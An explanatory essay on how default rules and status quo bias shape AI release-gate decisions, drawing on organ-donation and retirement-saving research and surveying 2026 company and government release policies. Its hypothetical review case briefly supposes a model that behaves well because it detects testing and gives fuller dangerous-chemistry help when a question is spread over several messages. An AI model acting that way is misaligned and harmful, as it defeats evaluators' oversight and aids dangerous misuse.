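# Default effects and status quo bias in decisions to release AI systems

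## Defaults, status quo bias and release gates

A default is the outcome that follows if the person deciding does nothing, as when a phone contract renews automatically. People end up with the default more often than their preferences alone would predict. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency since the 1980s, mostly in personal choices such as organ donation and retirement saving. It could also matter when a company is about to release an AI model. Reviewers look at the test results, and a rule determines what happens if they raise no objection, run out of time or cannot agree. Almost nobody has run experiments on AI release reviewers, so most of the evidence comes from other people in comparable positions.

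### Default effect, status quo bias, omission bias, inertia

The default effect is the change in how often people choose an option when it becomes the default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, measured it as the difference between the share of people who choose an option when they must opt out of it and the share who choose it when they must opt in. If 70 people in 100 keep a newsletter when the box is already ticked, and 45 in 100 tick an empty box themselves, the default effect is 25 percentage points. This difference does not show whether anyone chose badly.

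Status quo bias is the mistake of preferring the current state more than its merits justify. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it by giving 486 students a questionnaire. In one question, some students read that they had inherited money and could put it into any of four investments. Others read that a good part of the inheritance was already in one of the same four, and that the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. Across the questionnaire, students picked an option more often when the wording made it the current state. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, reran four of the scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three, including the investment question. The fourth, about the colour of a car, gave no substantial support.

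Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe an earlier study of theirs in which subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that risk but could itself kill, and subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Vaccinating would lower the child's overall risk at any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most subjects answered well below 9, and the reluctant ones set their limit at about 5 on average.

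Inertia, finally, is staying with an earlier choice or state after the reasons for it have changed.

The default can differ from the current state, as a monthly subscription shows. When a household pays for a home alarm service by card, doing nothing renews the subscription as long as the card is valid, so the default preserves the current state. If the bank issues a new card, doing nothing ends the subscription, and the household has to log in and enter the new details to keep it. People attached to the current state would enter them, while people who follow the default would let the service lapse.

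Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, followed ten large American subscription services through such card replacements. The services lost an average of 2 percentage points of their original subscribers in ordinary months, but 8 points a month in the two months around a replacement. The paper's interpretation is that many of these people had stopped valuing the service earlier but kept paying out of inertia. Omission bias could affect how people assigned blame if a house were burgled after its alarm subscription ended. A father who had cancelled the alarm the week before would probably be blamed more than one who had let it lapse with the old card, although both houses were equally unprotected.

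Psychologists have also tested status quo bias separately from omission bias, the preference for doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, used scenarios in which the current state would change unless somebody acted, and their subjects still preferred to do nothing. When both options required an action, the preference for the current state disappeared. However, Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments and a study by Schweitzer that they cite found some attachment to the current state independent of omission bias. The attachment is probably real, then, but a good part of what looks like status quo bias is reluctance to act.

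In one of the 1992 scenarios, as described in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020), an investment manager directs a switch to a different investment and asks the investor only whether he objects. Subjects attributed the most regret to an investor who objected, kept the old investment and lost money, and less to one who let the switch go through and lost money. Objecting seemed more regrettable even though it preserved the status quo. A release reviewer can be in the same position. Before a release, the public does not have the model, and if silence lets the release go ahead, anyone who wants to keep things as they are has to act.

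### Four designs for a release gate

A release gate is a point at which a model may not be released to more users or for more uses until a review is finished. Engineers have long used the same device, which they call a "hold point". The *Hold Point* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, defines it as a point in a repair beyond which work may not proceed until inspectors have done the required inspection. This definition comes from inspection codes for pressure vessels and piping. It does not cover what happens if the inspectors never report. For an AI release, there are four main ways to fill that gap.

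At a **default proceed gate**, the release goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Diplomats call this a silence procedure. In March 2020, when the pandemic made meetings impracticable, the UN General Assembly's *Decision 74/544* (2020) allowed its president to circulate draft decisions to all member states for at least 72 hours. If no state objected by the deadline, the draft counted as adopted.

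Every gate with a deadline needs a rule for what happens if the review is unfinished when the deadline comes. One possible rule is that the release proceeds. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006) has this rule for permits to provide services. If the authority has not responded in time, the law treats the authorisation as granted. The authority may extend the period once if the case is complex enough to justify it, but it must tell the applicant why before the original period ends. Countries may also make different arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest. The authority's silence may only mean that it has not finished reading the file, unlike in a silence procedure, where a state that says nothing for 72 hours has in effect agreed to the draft.

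At a default halt gate, the release waits until someone approves it. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, uses gates of this kind. Under its *Regulatory hold points*, the holder of a reactor licence submits documents to show that a stage of the work is complete, and cannot proceed without approval from the Commission or a designated officer. A reactor under refurbishment needs authorisation at each of four steps before it returns to service.

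**Required active choice** is a procedure with no default, in which the person must state a decision. Each reviewer would have to record "release" or "do not release" before anything else could happen. This is hard to sustain because reviewers fall ill or fail to answer, and whatever the organisers then do with a blank form is a default.

### The written default and the working default

The working default at a gate is the outcome people treat as normal in practice, which may differ from the written rule. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the investigation of the Teton Dam disaster, which found that the Bureau of Reclamation, the American agency responsible for the dam, had never halted construction of a dam once it had started, despite safety flaws that came to light during the work. They present this as a case of sunk costs, and money already spent may well explain most of it. Whatever the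 cause, an engineer at the agency with a worrying measurement would have faced a record in which building had always continued.

Psychological research gives a reason to expect working defaults to matter. Feldman and colleagues argue that people judge action and inaction against what they consider normal, and that this sense of normal comes from past behaviour, social norms and expectations as well as from formal defaults. They cite an experiment in which an earlier loss had created the expectation that a decision maker would respond. The usual pattern of more regret after acting than after not acting weakened, and in some conditions reversed.

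A published launch date also creates an expectation of release. Suppose a company's written rule is "halt until approved", but every previous model was approved on schedule and the sales team has already promised customers a date. Withholding approval would then feel like intervening, and the gate would work much like one that defaults to proceeding. Conversely, if a team never ships without one respected tester's approval, a rule of "proceed unless someone objects" in effect defaults to halting.

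### Five reviewers and ten days

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. Five reviewers have ten days to examine a new model, and the company has scheduled the launch for day eleven. Three reviewers are satisfied. The fourth has noticed that in a few test runs the model gave fuller help with a dangerous chemistry question when the tester spread it over several messages, but she cannot tell whether this is a pattern or chance. The fifth suspects that the model behaved well partly because it could detect that it was being tested, and he would need weeks to find out. By day ten, neither can prove there is a problem. The consequences below follow from the rules alone, and evidence would be needed to show how real reviewers would behave under them.

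If the release proceeds unless someone objects, the two reviewers' doubts count only if they raise them as objections by day ten. A reviewer who has doubts but stays silent leaves the same record as a colleague who found nothing wrong. The doubts can stop the launch if the company accepts an objection such as "I have seen something odd and need two more weeks", but not if it requires a demonstrated failure, which neither reviewer has.

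Under a timeout rule that favours release, if doubters ask for further tests in good faith and the review is still open on day eleven, the model is released anyway. The harder a question is to answer, the more likely it is that the deadline will pass first. An extension clause like the one in the European directive would help, but only if somebody writes up the reasons for the extension before day ten.

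If the default is to halt, the two reviewers with doubts don't have to prove anything, because the people who want to launch must get approval. How much this protects against a release depends heavily on who must approve it. If all five reviewers must sign, either doubter can hold the model back by doing nothing. If three signatures are enough, the satisfied reviewers can approve the release despite the doubts. If a single executive signs, the doubts matter only if they reach her and she gives them weight.

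Active choice would at least reveal the doubts of the fourth and fifth reviewers, who could no longer appear satisfied by saying nothing. But the company would still need a rule for a vote of three to two, and if the form offered only "release" and "do not release", a reviewer who thought there was perhaps a one in five chance of a serious problem would have to round that up or down.

### When following a default is a bias

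A reviewer who accepts a default is not necessarily biased. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list several good reasons for keeping the status quo. The effort or expense of switching can outweigh the benefit. A fresh analysis can take more effort than it is worth, in which case it makes sense to do the analysis once and keep the result. And people who have forgotten why they made a choice may reasonably assume they had good reasons for it. Each of these reasons has a counterpart in release reviews. If the company sets a gate to "proceed" only for models that have already passed a demanding earlier review, the default carries information, and a reviewer with weak evidence of her own should give it weight.

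In one of their two models of subscribers, Einav and colleagues specify how the effort of making a change affects who stays. Let *v* be what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price, and let *κ* be the effort of making a change, measured in money. In an ordinary month, cancelling takes effort, so the subscriber stays whenever *v* > −*κ*. In a month when the payment card changes, renewing takes effort, so the subscriber stays only if *v* > *κ*. A subscriber whose *v* lies between −*κ* and *κ* therefore stays in an ordinary month but leaves when the card changes, even though they value the service the same in both.

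The model applies to a release if *v* is the net benefit a reviewer expects from launching on time and *κ* is the burden of going against the default, such as the hours needed to write up a case or a quarrel with colleagues. If *κ* is 3 on the same scale as *v*, a reviewer who puts *v* at −10 will try to stop the launch under either default. A reviewer who puts *v* at −1 will let the launch happen if the gate defaults to proceed, but withhold approval if it defaults to halt. In this model, defaults matter most for people with suspicions but little proof, like the fourth and fifth reviewers, and those people can be rational. A default effect alone is therefore not proof of bias.

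A default creates bias when the same evidence leads to different decisions only because the default differs. To test for this, one would give the same reviewers the same file, make objecting and approving equally burdensome, ensure that the default tells them nothing about the model, and then reverse the default. If the decision changes, bias is the remaining explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser came fairly close to these conditions, since their scenarios ruled out switching costs either explicitly or by context. They concede, however, that in a couple of their questions, such as one about dividing a safety budget, a student could reasonably have supposed that someone had chosen the existing arrangement for good reason.

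Some features of a gate, such as the ten-day length of the review, lie on a scale and have no opposite to switch to. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a useful check for these in *The Reversal Test*. Someone who opposes a longer review should say whether a shorter one would be better. If they think it would not, they should give a reason for thinking that ten days happens to be about the best length. There may be such a reason, and in the passage reproduced on LessWrong's *Reversal test* page, Bostrom and Ord grant that a preference for the status quo can often meet the challenge.

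A decision can pass the test for bias and still be good only for the person who made it. If the fourth reviewer keeps quiet because objecting would mean a week of extra work and lose her the goodwill of her manager, she has not reasoned badly. But the company still releases the model on day eleven, and nobody else knows about the chemistry question. Training her to think more clearly would not help. The company would have to make it easier for her to object, or change what happens when she says nothing.

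## How large default effects are: organ donation, retirement saving and pooled studies

The more strongly defaults influence decisions, the more a company could gain by changing what happens when a reviewer says nothing. The best evidence on the strength of defaults comes from organ donation and retirement saving, where governments and employers have changed the default for large numbers of people. In both cases, the change had a large effect on what people were signed up for, but a much smaller effect on how many organs were donated or how much money was saved.

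### Registered consent

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, describe an online experiment that they first published in 2003. They asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined having moved to a state where people were donors only if they signed up (opt-in). A second group read that everyone there was a donor unless they objected (opt-out). A third had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to donate was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. Agreement was therefore 40 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in, even though people could change the default answer with a mouse click.

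Almost all of this difference came from the opt-in default, which lowered consent by 37 points compared with the group that had no default. The opt-out default raised it by 3 points, which could easily be chance. If the 79% consent rate without a default reflects what people want when they have to decide, opt-out had little effect because it already matched most people's preferences, while opt-in left out many people who were willing to donate.

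The researchers also compared European countries. In the four with opt-in rules, the share of people who had registered as donors ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out rules, the share who had not objected ranged from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, but the registration rate did not change.

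Germany counts a person who has never thought about donation as refusing, while Austria counts the same person as consenting. The gap between these national figures therefore shows how few people in either system go against the default, but not how many would say yes if asked.

### Organs actually donated

Consent helps a patient only if a transplant follows. Johnson and Goldstein also looked at donations from people who died between 1991 and 2001. After adjusting for transplant facilities, education and religion, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of 16%. The difference in registered consent was larger, with rates at least three times as high in every opt-out country as in any opt-in country.

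Other comparisons of countries have been more favourable to opt-out. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) reviewed 14 of them and put the average advantage of opt-out countries at roughly 30%, but the individual results vary a lot. One study found 13% to 18% more deceased donors under opt-out and another found 57% more, while two comparisons of ten European countries without statistical controls found no visible difference.

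Countries with different defaults also differ in their hospitals, religions and road deaths, and statistical adjustment may not remove the effects of all these differences. A better test is to compare donation in the same country before and after it switches defaults. Steffel and colleagues list several such studies, most of which found that donation increased. In Belgium, for example, kidney donations roughly doubled after the country adopted opt-out in 1986. But they warn that these studies typically did not account for other changes happening at the same time.

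Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) did allow for such trends in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*. They followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, the only five of 39 opt-out countries with usable records from before and after a real change in practice. The odds that a person became a deceased donor rose by about 2.7% a year whatever the policy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the new default with growth that was already happening. After adjusting for that trend, the switch to opt-out was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with an uncertainty range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. Donations did not grow faster after the switch either.

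*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in donor numbers between 2000 and 2023 in six countries that switched to opt-out and 18 that kept opt-in. Relative to the countries that kept opt-in, the annual number of deceased donors in those that switched rose by 1.2 per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by a statistically significant 4.6 per million, or 29%. The total number of donors fell slightly, but this could be due to chance.

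Individual countries differed from the average. Güntürkün and colleagues estimate that the switch added about five deceased donors per million in both Argentina and Wales, but reduced the number by about three per million in England. The fall they found in living donors may partly reflect the pandemic. It was statistically significant in only three individual countries, England, Scotland and the Netherlands, and all three switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting planned surgery. The comparison countries went through the pandemic too, but perhaps not to the same degree.

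The two newer studies are still better evidence of the effect of switching defaults than the comparisons behind the 30% figure, because they measure change within countries and account for what would have happened without the switch. Their results are consistent with a modest gain in deceased donors in some places, but they do not support the idea that a sixfold difference in registrations would produce anything close to a sixfold difference in organs.

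### The decisions that come after registration

Defaults changed registered consent more than they changed donations, because a donation also depends on later events and on decisions by several other people. The person must die in circumstances that leave the organs usable. Hospital staff must recognise that donation is possible, a coordinator usually speaks to the family, and a surgical team has to be available.

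The default's effect depends mostly on the family's role. Steffel and colleagues report that relatives almost always make the final decision, officially or unofficially. Austria is an exception, since doctors there recover organs without consulting relatives unless the dead person had opted out. In Chile, Sweden and Wales, the next of kin must agree. A wish stated by either the dead person or the relatives overrides the default, so the default decides only the cases where nobody has stated one. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that a switch to opt-out would yield between 0% and 5% more organs where doctors respect the family's preferences.

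An opt-out default can also make the family's decision harder. If a woman is a donor only because she never objected, her husband can't tell whether she agreed or never thought about it, whereas he would know what she wanted if she had signed a donor card. In experiments cited by Dallacker and colleagues, people regarded a presumed wish as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. Family refusals rose after Chile adopted opt-out but did not change after Wales did.

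Hospitals and coordinators affect donation rates independently of the default. Spain, which has the highest donation rate in the world, adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations began to rise only about ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues note that researchers attribute the rise to other changes, such as a national network of transplant coordinators and training programmes. The form of the request also matters. In one study in Steffel and colleagues' review, 82% of families agreed to cornea donation when asked in person, against 55% when asked by telephone.

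People's recorded answers can differ from what happens next, even before their families are involved. In an experiment by Moseley and Stoker, also in the review, 4,005 British adults could visit the official donor registry at the end of a survey. Having to untick a box to avoid the visit, rather than tick one to make it, raised the rate of consent and visits by 53%, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration.

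### Believing that the shortage was over

The fall in living donors suggests that a default can change behaviour it does not apply to. An opt-out law covers only organs donated after death, and does not affect whether someone may give a kidney to a friend. Güntürkün and colleagues suspected that people under opt-out thought the country already had enough organs, and tested this in a survey and three randomised experiments.

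The survey asked 435 people in Germany (opt-in) and Austria (opt-out). Austrians believed more strongly that existing donors covered the need. They were also less willing to give an organ while alive to a friend, a distant relative, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to close family.

Austria and Germany differ in other ways, so the first experiment assigned the rule at random. In it, 1,721 people read a description of a country with either opt-in or opt-out, where either 15% or 85% of people had registered as donors. Opt-out significantly reduced willingness to give to people outside the close family only when the described registration rate was high. The high rate was also the main reason people thought the supply of organs was sufficient. Opt-out combined with a high registration rate seems to have reassured people more than opt-out alone.

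The other two experiments tried to correct the belief. In one, 1,582 Germans read about a country's default, and some also read about an organ shortage. Those who read about the shortage were less likely to think that supply was sufficient and more willing to give to a stranger. The effect on the belief was largest under opt-out. In the other, 1,225 people in Switzerland, which was preparing to adopt opt-out, read a standard, an optimistic or a realistic description of the coming law. The realistic description, which explained that the law would not end the shortage, lowered the belief that it would. The standard and optimistic descriptions had similar results, which suggests that people were already optimistic.

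All four studies measured what people said they would do, and few people ever have to decide whether to give a kidney to an acquaintance. In the pooled data from the first three, the belief that supply was sufficient statistically accounted for a little over half of the drop in willingness to give to friends, distant relatives and acquaintances. This belief therefore plausibly explains part of the fall in living donors, but probably not all of it.

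### Retirement saving

Researchers can trace a default's effect more closely in retirement saving, because employers record contributions every month. Many American employees have a 401(k), a workplace account that they pay part of their salary into, often with a matching contribution from their employer. Under an opt-in plan, new employees contribute nothing until they sign up, while under automatic enrolment the employer deducts a set share of their pay unless they refuse.

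In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that had introduced automatic enrolment in its retirement savings plan. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a summary that Madrian co-wrote, reports that participation rose from 37% to 86% among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months. Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically had kept both the default contribution amount and the default investments.

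Many employees also kept the preset contribution rate. At another company that enrolled people at 3% of pay, 28% of employees were still saving exactly 3% after 15 to 24 months. After the company raised the default to 6%, only 4% of new employees were saving 3%, and about half were saving 6%. A low default can therefore lead some people to save less than they otherwise would. Johnson and Goldstein point out that the 3% default at the company Madrian and Shea studied reduced the number of people who chose to save more than 3%.

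Participation is still only the recorded decision. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined how much extra money stayed in the accounts. They compared 62,430 people whom nine firms hired in the year after a new automatic policy with 55,937 whom the same firms hired in the year before. For each employee they calculated a constant saving rate, meaning the share of pay that would have produced the same final balance if the employee had saved it every month and withdrawn nothing:

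*c* = 12 × *b* × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(*T*/12) − 1)

Here *b* is the balance left after any withdrawal on leaving, as a fraction of a year's pay, *T* is the number of months in the job, and 1.05 reflects an assumed return of 5% a year. An employee who leaves after two years with a tenth of a year's pay in the account has a rate of about 4.8%. The measure can be used to compare people who stay for different lengths of time.

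Four of the firms introduced only automatic enrolment. The table shows how Choi and colleagues' average estimate for those firms changes as the analysis accounts for more factors.

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving (% of pay) | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.20 | – |
| Actual contributions over five years | 1.84 | 0.36 |
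| Employer contributions forfeited on leaving early | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| Withdrawals, mostly on leaving | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The first loss occurs because people under the old rule catch up. Many who did not sign up at first did so later, or raised their contributions faster than their automatically enrolled colleagues. Employees were also less passive than the early research suggested. About half of those still at these firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

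The second loss comes from the rules on employer contributions. At two of the four firms, employees had no right to keep these contributions until they had worked there for more than three years, and more than half of new employees left within five years. Part of the gain from automatic enrolment therefore went back to the employer.

Withdrawals cause the largest loss. Across the nine firms, employees cashed out an average of 42% of their balance when they left. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 without asking and send a cheque, and almost all of the money in such accounts left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the people it enrolled were especially at risk of this.

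The remaining increase is 0.62% of pay, a little over a quarter of the first estimate. Employees still save about a fifth more than under the old rule, and the policy costs little. The estimate is uncertain because it averages only four firms, whose results ranged from 0.08% to 1.37%. Borrowing may also offset some of the extra saving. Beshears and colleagues report that at small British employers, each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to pensions and £7 to unsecured debt.

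People also refuse defaults more often than the enrolment figures suggest. Some plans raise the contribution by 1% of pay every year unless the employee objects. Earlier research found that about 85% of people accepted this. Choi and colleagues examined 21 firms, where an average of 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. At the firms that already had automatic enrolment, adding these increases raised long-run saving by only about 0.2% of pay.

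### Requiring an answer

Active choice worked well for retirement saving at one employer but has worked poorly in another setting. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that at first required new employees to state a contribution rate by a deadline and later switched to opt-in. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and the opt-in system took two and a half years to reach the same level. Most of these employees apparently wanted to save and had been putting it off.

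In 2011, California began asking residents directly whether they wanted to be organ donors. Over the following months, consent fell by 2 to 3 percentage points relative to other states, according to Steffel and colleagues. People could avoid the question, and the state treated those who did as non-donors. In Virginia, which had introduced a similar question earlier, about 24% of people gave no preference.

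### Pooled estimates

Organ donation and retirement saving are the most famous examples, and famous examples may be unusually strong ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from many kinds of decision, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices they calculated it from the share choosing the option under opt-out, *p*₁, and under opt-in, *p*₂:

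*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

By this formula, the 82% and 42% in the online donation experiment give a *d* of about 0.86. The same *d* can mean a larger or smaller change in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. A *d* of 0.68 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to 81%, or from 5% to 29%. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

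Results vary widely around that average. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two found that the default made people significantly less likely to choose the option it was meant to encourage. Almost all of the variation (98%) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect in any particular setting, including a release gate.

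A second dispute concerns unpublished studies. Journals prefer positive findings, so a pool of published studies may exaggerate an effect. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one type of nudge. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the analysis covered 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43. Mertens and colleagues themselves reported a moderate bias towards positive results.

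Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. They reanalysed the same data by combining several models of how unpublished studies might distort the record, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the figure for this group was 0.23.

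The table converts these estimates into percentages with the arcsine formula, for an option that half of people would choose without the nudge.

| Estimate | *d* | Share choosing the option, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 81% |
| All nudges, Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 71% |
| All nudges, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 52% |
| Structural nudges, before correction | 0.58 | 77% |
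| Structural nudges, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 0.12 | 56% |
| Structural nudges, corrected, most precise results only | 0.23 | 61% |

Mertens and colleagues had already estimated that severe bias could reduce the effect to 0.08, but argued that the pattern of results only partly supported assuming such severe bias. They also published a reply to Maier and colleagues and two other groups of critics. One of those groups, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), agreed in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* that an average across all nudges is not very informative, and urged researchers to find out when and where particular nudges work. But they named defaults as one of the few exceptions where large and consistent effects could be expected.

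The evidence supports that exception, at least for recorded choices. Maier and colleagues found the evidence on structural nudges inconclusive, which is weaker than finding no effect, and their category includes changes other than defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that the studies missing from their own collection were mainly ones with large effects, though such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Choi and colleagues, who selected firms mainly for the quality of their data, found in company records that automatic enrolment raised participation by 72 percentage points at one firm and 30 at another within months. Publication bias may well have inflated the average of 0.68, but it could not have produced these increases.

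### From donors and savers to release gates

A release reviewer studies a file for days as part of a job, while many donors and savers hardly think about their choice. The percentages above therefore cannot predict how many reviewers would follow a default. Findings about what happens to a decision after it is recorded may apply better to release reviews, because that depends less on who made the decision than on what other people can do afterwards. The discussion that follows is still inference.

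Defaults change recorded decisions more reliably than final outcomes. If the company with five reviewers and ten days changed its gate from "proceed unless someone objects" to "halt until approved", the record on day eleven might well change from "released" to "waiting". But the product team could resubmit the same model two weeks later, or an executive could overrule the reviewers. Halted models might still be released eventually, just as some employees signed up late. The delay would still be useful if someone used it to find out whether the chemistry answers were a pattern. To learn what the gate achieves, the company would need to check what had happened to halted models several months later, because the number of halts, like the number of registered donors, only measures recorded decisions.

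Fewer people may be able to undo a default that lets a release proceed than a default in organ donation or retirement saving. A family can refuse a donation before surgery, and an employee can leave a savings plan after being enrolled. Once a model is public, any harm can begin the same day. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall the copies. A default to proceed may therefore determine the outcome more fully than a default to halt does.

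A protective default can also make people elsewhere less careful. If everyone at the company knows that no model ships without approval, an engineer may skip a test because they assume the reviewers will run it, and the team that watches for misuse after launch may expect to find less. In the donation experiments, the high registration rate contributed most to the belief that the problem was solved. A notice that reviewers had examined every release that year could similarly reassure staff, even if each review lasted only ten days and nobody had time to find out whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

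## Which way AI release gates default in 2026

In late 2026, almost every government gate for AI releases, in force or proposed, allows a release unless an official acts to stop it. Some companies' own rules instead require approval before a release, but the company that wants to launch gives that approval itself. The gates also differ in how hard it is to stop a release and in what happens when a deadline passes.

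### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks since September 2023 and keeps a public log of its versions (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 2, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, a model that reached certain "capability thresholds" needed stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic therefore had to judge whether a model had reached each threshold before it could know which safeguards the model needed. Doubt about the answer was a reason to hold back, at least on paper.

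If a model crossed the research threshold, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explained how it had reduced them. It owed no such case for a model below the threshold, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model was below it. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

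The log also records that Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late under the first version of the policy, which called for them every three months. Anthropic reported the lapse, said the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months in the next version. Nothing in its account suggests that the lapse delayed anything.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. A later update allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The update did not give the trust approval over model releases.

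Critics have read version 3 of Anthropic's policy as leaving no release gate at all, and its change log mostly supports that reading. None of the listed changes requires a release to wait for a Risk Report or anyone's signature. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, but it would have that freedom without the policy. The policy still defines capability thresholds, and Anthropic revised the one for chemical and biological weapons in May. Even so, whether a worrying report would delay a launch seems to depend mainly on what the company does by default.

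In November 2026 Anthropic added a gate that restricts its own use of new models rather than the public's. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. As described, it does not require anyone to approve the model at the end, so the research can begin on day 15 by default. The wait therefore protects against a dangerous model only if someone spends the two weeks looking for a reason to extend it.

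The delay itself may still have some value. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By the group's median estimate, keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These projections come from a model with wide uncertainty.

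### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area such as biology. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar rule for models that reach a "critical capability level". Before general release, the developers must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate.

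Both gates halt release by default, but neither gives anyone outside the company a vote, and OpenAI's leadership can approve a launch against the advisory group's recommendation. The requirement for safeguards also applies only once the company decides that its model is capable enough to need them, so a reviewer who thinks the tests underestimated the model must first convince the company of that.

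### Government gates already in force

In the United States, the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order does not require a licence. If a developer never offers access, or the government reaches no view within 30 days, the release goes ahead.

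Several states, including California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), have laws on the most capable AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a draft federal bill from June. Under the draft, which largely matches the state laws on this point, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, on matters such as intended uses, risk assessments and steps to reduce the risks. The developer does not have to wait for an official to read the report before releasing the model.

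The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, combines two defaults. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds, so the default within the company is to hold the model back. The regulator's default is to allow release, because the company must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market but does not need the Office's approval. The model can then stay on the market unless the European Commission requires the company to restrict or withdraw it.

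### Proposals for new gates

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes the clearest timeout rule. Before public release, the most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy without penalty.

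The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects in a marked-up copy of the blueprint that such a gate constrains releases only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, an evaluation takes 20 days, and CAISI has two teams. If four developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two evaluations on day 20 and the other two would take until day 40. Half the models go out without a completed evaluation, even though nobody broke a rule or worked slowly. With four teams, CAISI would finish all the evaluations in time.

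CAISI could not stop a release even if it finished early and found something alarming, so the timeout would mainly affect how much the public learns. The blueprint would require developers to disclose CAISI's findings and how they responded to them, and an unfinished evaluation has few findings to disclose.

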